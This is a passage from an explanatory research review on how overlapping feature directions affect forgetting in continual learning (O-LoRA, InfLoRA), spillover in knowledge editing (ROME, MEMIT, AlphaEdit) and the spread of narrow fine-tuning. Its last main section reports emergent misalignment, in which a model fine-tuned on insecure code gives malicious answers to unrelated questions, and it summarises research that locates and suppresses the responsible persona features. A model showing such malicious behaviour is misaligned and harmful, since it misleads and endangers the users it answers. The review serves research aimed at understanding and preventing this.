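| New adapter for each task, no constraint | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Separate model for each task | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| One model trained on all tasks at once | 80.0% | 76.5% |

O-LoRA outperforms new adapters without the orthogonality constraint by 9.4 points on the short benchmark and 8.4 on the long one, so the benefit lasts as tasks accumulate. This comparison is the best measure of what orthogonality adds, but part of the difference may come from tuning, since the strength of the penalty was adjusted for individual tasks.

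O-LoRA goes from 5.8 points ahead of separate models to 8.5 points behind them. The constraint may make later tasks harder to learn, or the model may have forgotten more of the earlier ones, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two. The different kinds of tasks in the long benchmark may also contribute. A shortage of dimensions probably isn't the cause. If each adapter has eight columns, 15 tasks use only 120 of T5-large's 1,024 dimensions, which would be enough for 128 tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested hundreds of tasks.

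Orthogonal updates also helped a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model keep its general knowledge. Before learning the short benchmark, the model scored 37.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Afterwards it scored 33.6% with O-LoRA and 28.6% with unconstrained new adapters. O-LoRA therefore preserved about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing, while the unconstrained adapters preserved less than a third.

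As its formula is written, O-LoRA lets a new adapter respond to old inputs and only makes the resulting changes point in new directions, which later layers may or may not use. InfLoRA addresses this by making new adapters orthogonal to the gradients of old tasks, as *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In a linear layer, those gradients are built from the old inputs, so the new adapter doesn't respond to those inputs. This protection is closer to that in the ten-dimensional example and should have the same drawback. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) develops O-LoRA further.

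### How old features fade

Separate directions may protect old features less than one would expect. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, studied a toy network that learns feature directions wᵢ together with a readout v for each task. For a single input, a training step changes the direction of feature i by

η × (correct output − prediction) × fᵢ × v

A training example doesn't move the direction of a feature that is absent from it, however much that direction overlaps with others. A feature that is present can move even if it started out orthogonal. Suppose an old feature has the direction (1, 0), a new one has (0, 1), and the output weights v are (0, 0.5). If both features are present with a strength of 1 and the correct output is 1, the prediction is only 0.5. One gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of η = 0.1, moves the old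 feature to (1, 0.025), so it now overlaps with the new one. To keep features orthogonal, we would have to maintain the constraint during later training.

In the toy experiments, forgetting was worst when all features were present in every task but each task needed only some of them, and mildest when the tasks used entirely different features. The formula treats each direction as if training could adjust it independently, but features in a real network share weights. When Masip and colleagues added layers, the network forgot earlier tasks even if the tasks shared no features.

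They then trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence and tracked its features with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. As accuracy on old classes fell, the features weakened, but the overlap between important ones stayed largely stable. To check whether the classifier was using the wrong directions, the researchers built a new one from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first pair of classes but barely helped with the others, so the weakening seems to have been the main cause of the lost accuracy. Pushing features' directions apart doesn't prevent this, because two features can stay at right angles while both weaken. The experiment was small, though, and overlap was higher in a variant where the network had to distinguish all the classes at once.

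Overlap may still make weak features more vulnerable to forgetting. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) compressed 50 known features into as few as five dimensions and introduced them over a series of tasks. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others faded most, while strong ones lasted even with a lot of overlap. The study varied how rare the features were but did not set their overlap independently, so this result is a correlation. The network also rehearsed old examples throughout, and the study tracked feature strength without linking it to accuracy.

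### When an edit changes a second fact

Edits to stored facts provide a more direct link between overlap and unwanted changes. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat a weight matrix W as a lookup table. A key k, the activations for a subject such as a person's name, retrieves a value Wk, which contains information about that subject. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive what happens to another key kⱼ when an edit gives the key kₑ a new value. The value for kⱼ shifts by p times the change in the value for kₑ, where

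p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

and C is the covariance matrix of the model's keys. There is no spillover if the keys are orthogonal after whitening, even if their ordinary dot product is not zero.

Small overlaps can add up over many edits. If p is 0.02, one edit shifts an unrelated fact by 2% of the edit's size. After 1,000 edits of equal size in random directions, the total shift is about 63% of one edit's size, and it is larger if the edits point in similar directions.

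Hu and colleagues measured the overlap, p, between 128 subjects in eleven language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every layer of every model had some overlap, though p was closer to zero in larger models. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French one man's native language would also make it the other's.

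The very high p in this example may come from the names' similar endings more than from a shortage of dimensions. Both names end in "ovsky", and another pair with a very high p, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", also has similar endings. If the key comes from the last token of the name, as it does in ROME, the first layer can do little to combine that token with the rest of the name.

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason models break down after dozens or hundreds of edits. They derive how overlap causes spillover, but they did not test whether reducing the overlap lets a model take more edits before breaking down. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which edits long passages in Llama 3.1 8B piece by piece, comes closer to changing the overlap. Pieces of fixed length often have such similar keys that one edit overwrites another. Splitting the text at surprising words instead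 makes the keys more orthogonal without changing the model's features.

AlphaEdit, an extension of MEMIT, constrains the edit itself by projecting it away from the keys of existing knowledge. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that with AlphaEdit, facts still interfered with each other across languages, and edits often had almost no effect in the target language, or the opposite of the intended one. MEMIT had a similar problem without the projection, so blocking overlap may not explain why corrections fail to spread to other languages. *SUIT* (2025) confines edits to features relevant to the fact being edited.

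A model with orthogonal concepts might be easier to edit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that superposition limits how local an edit can be, but notes that the limit may be less strict for models trained to disentangle their features.

### When narrow fine-tuning spreads

Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify several "misaligned persona" features, and a toxic persona feature controlled the behavior most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's alignment.

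In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose a small set of features that controlled the misaligned behavior and discouraged the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data.

This is good evidence that the effect depends on particular features, but it doesn't show that overlap is responsible. If insecure code and malicious advice both depend on the same persona feature, orthogonality wouldn't help, because fine-tuning could strengthen that feature directly. If the direction for insecure code merely overlaps with a direction for malice, strengthening one also raises the measured value of the other, and separating them should reduce the spread. Blocking the persona or malice feature would reduce the spread in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have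 to change the angle between the insecure code and malice directions while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

### The experiment that would answer the question

We found no study that makes concepts orthogonal during pretraining and then measures what the model learns later. The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who found that monosemantic image features reduced overfitting when there were few labels. However, they did not impose orthogonality or test a sequence of tasks.

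Researchers could test this directly by training pairs of small transformers on data with known features. One model in each pair would have a penalty on the overlap between features, and the other would have an equally strong penalty on the overlap between random directions. Both should reach the same pretraining loss, since otherwise the model with the feature penalty might learn more slowly only because it started out weaker. Both would then learn a series of new tasks, some related to the old features and some not. After each task, the researchers would measure accuracy separately on the new task and on all the earlier ones. Half the runs would keep the penalty during this later training, and half would drop it.

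If the constrained model falls behind because it lacks free dimensions, it should do so gradually as tasks accumulate, and making it wider should help. If it falls behind because related concepts can't share directions, it should learn unrelated tasks normally but fall behind on the first related one, even if it has free dimensions left.
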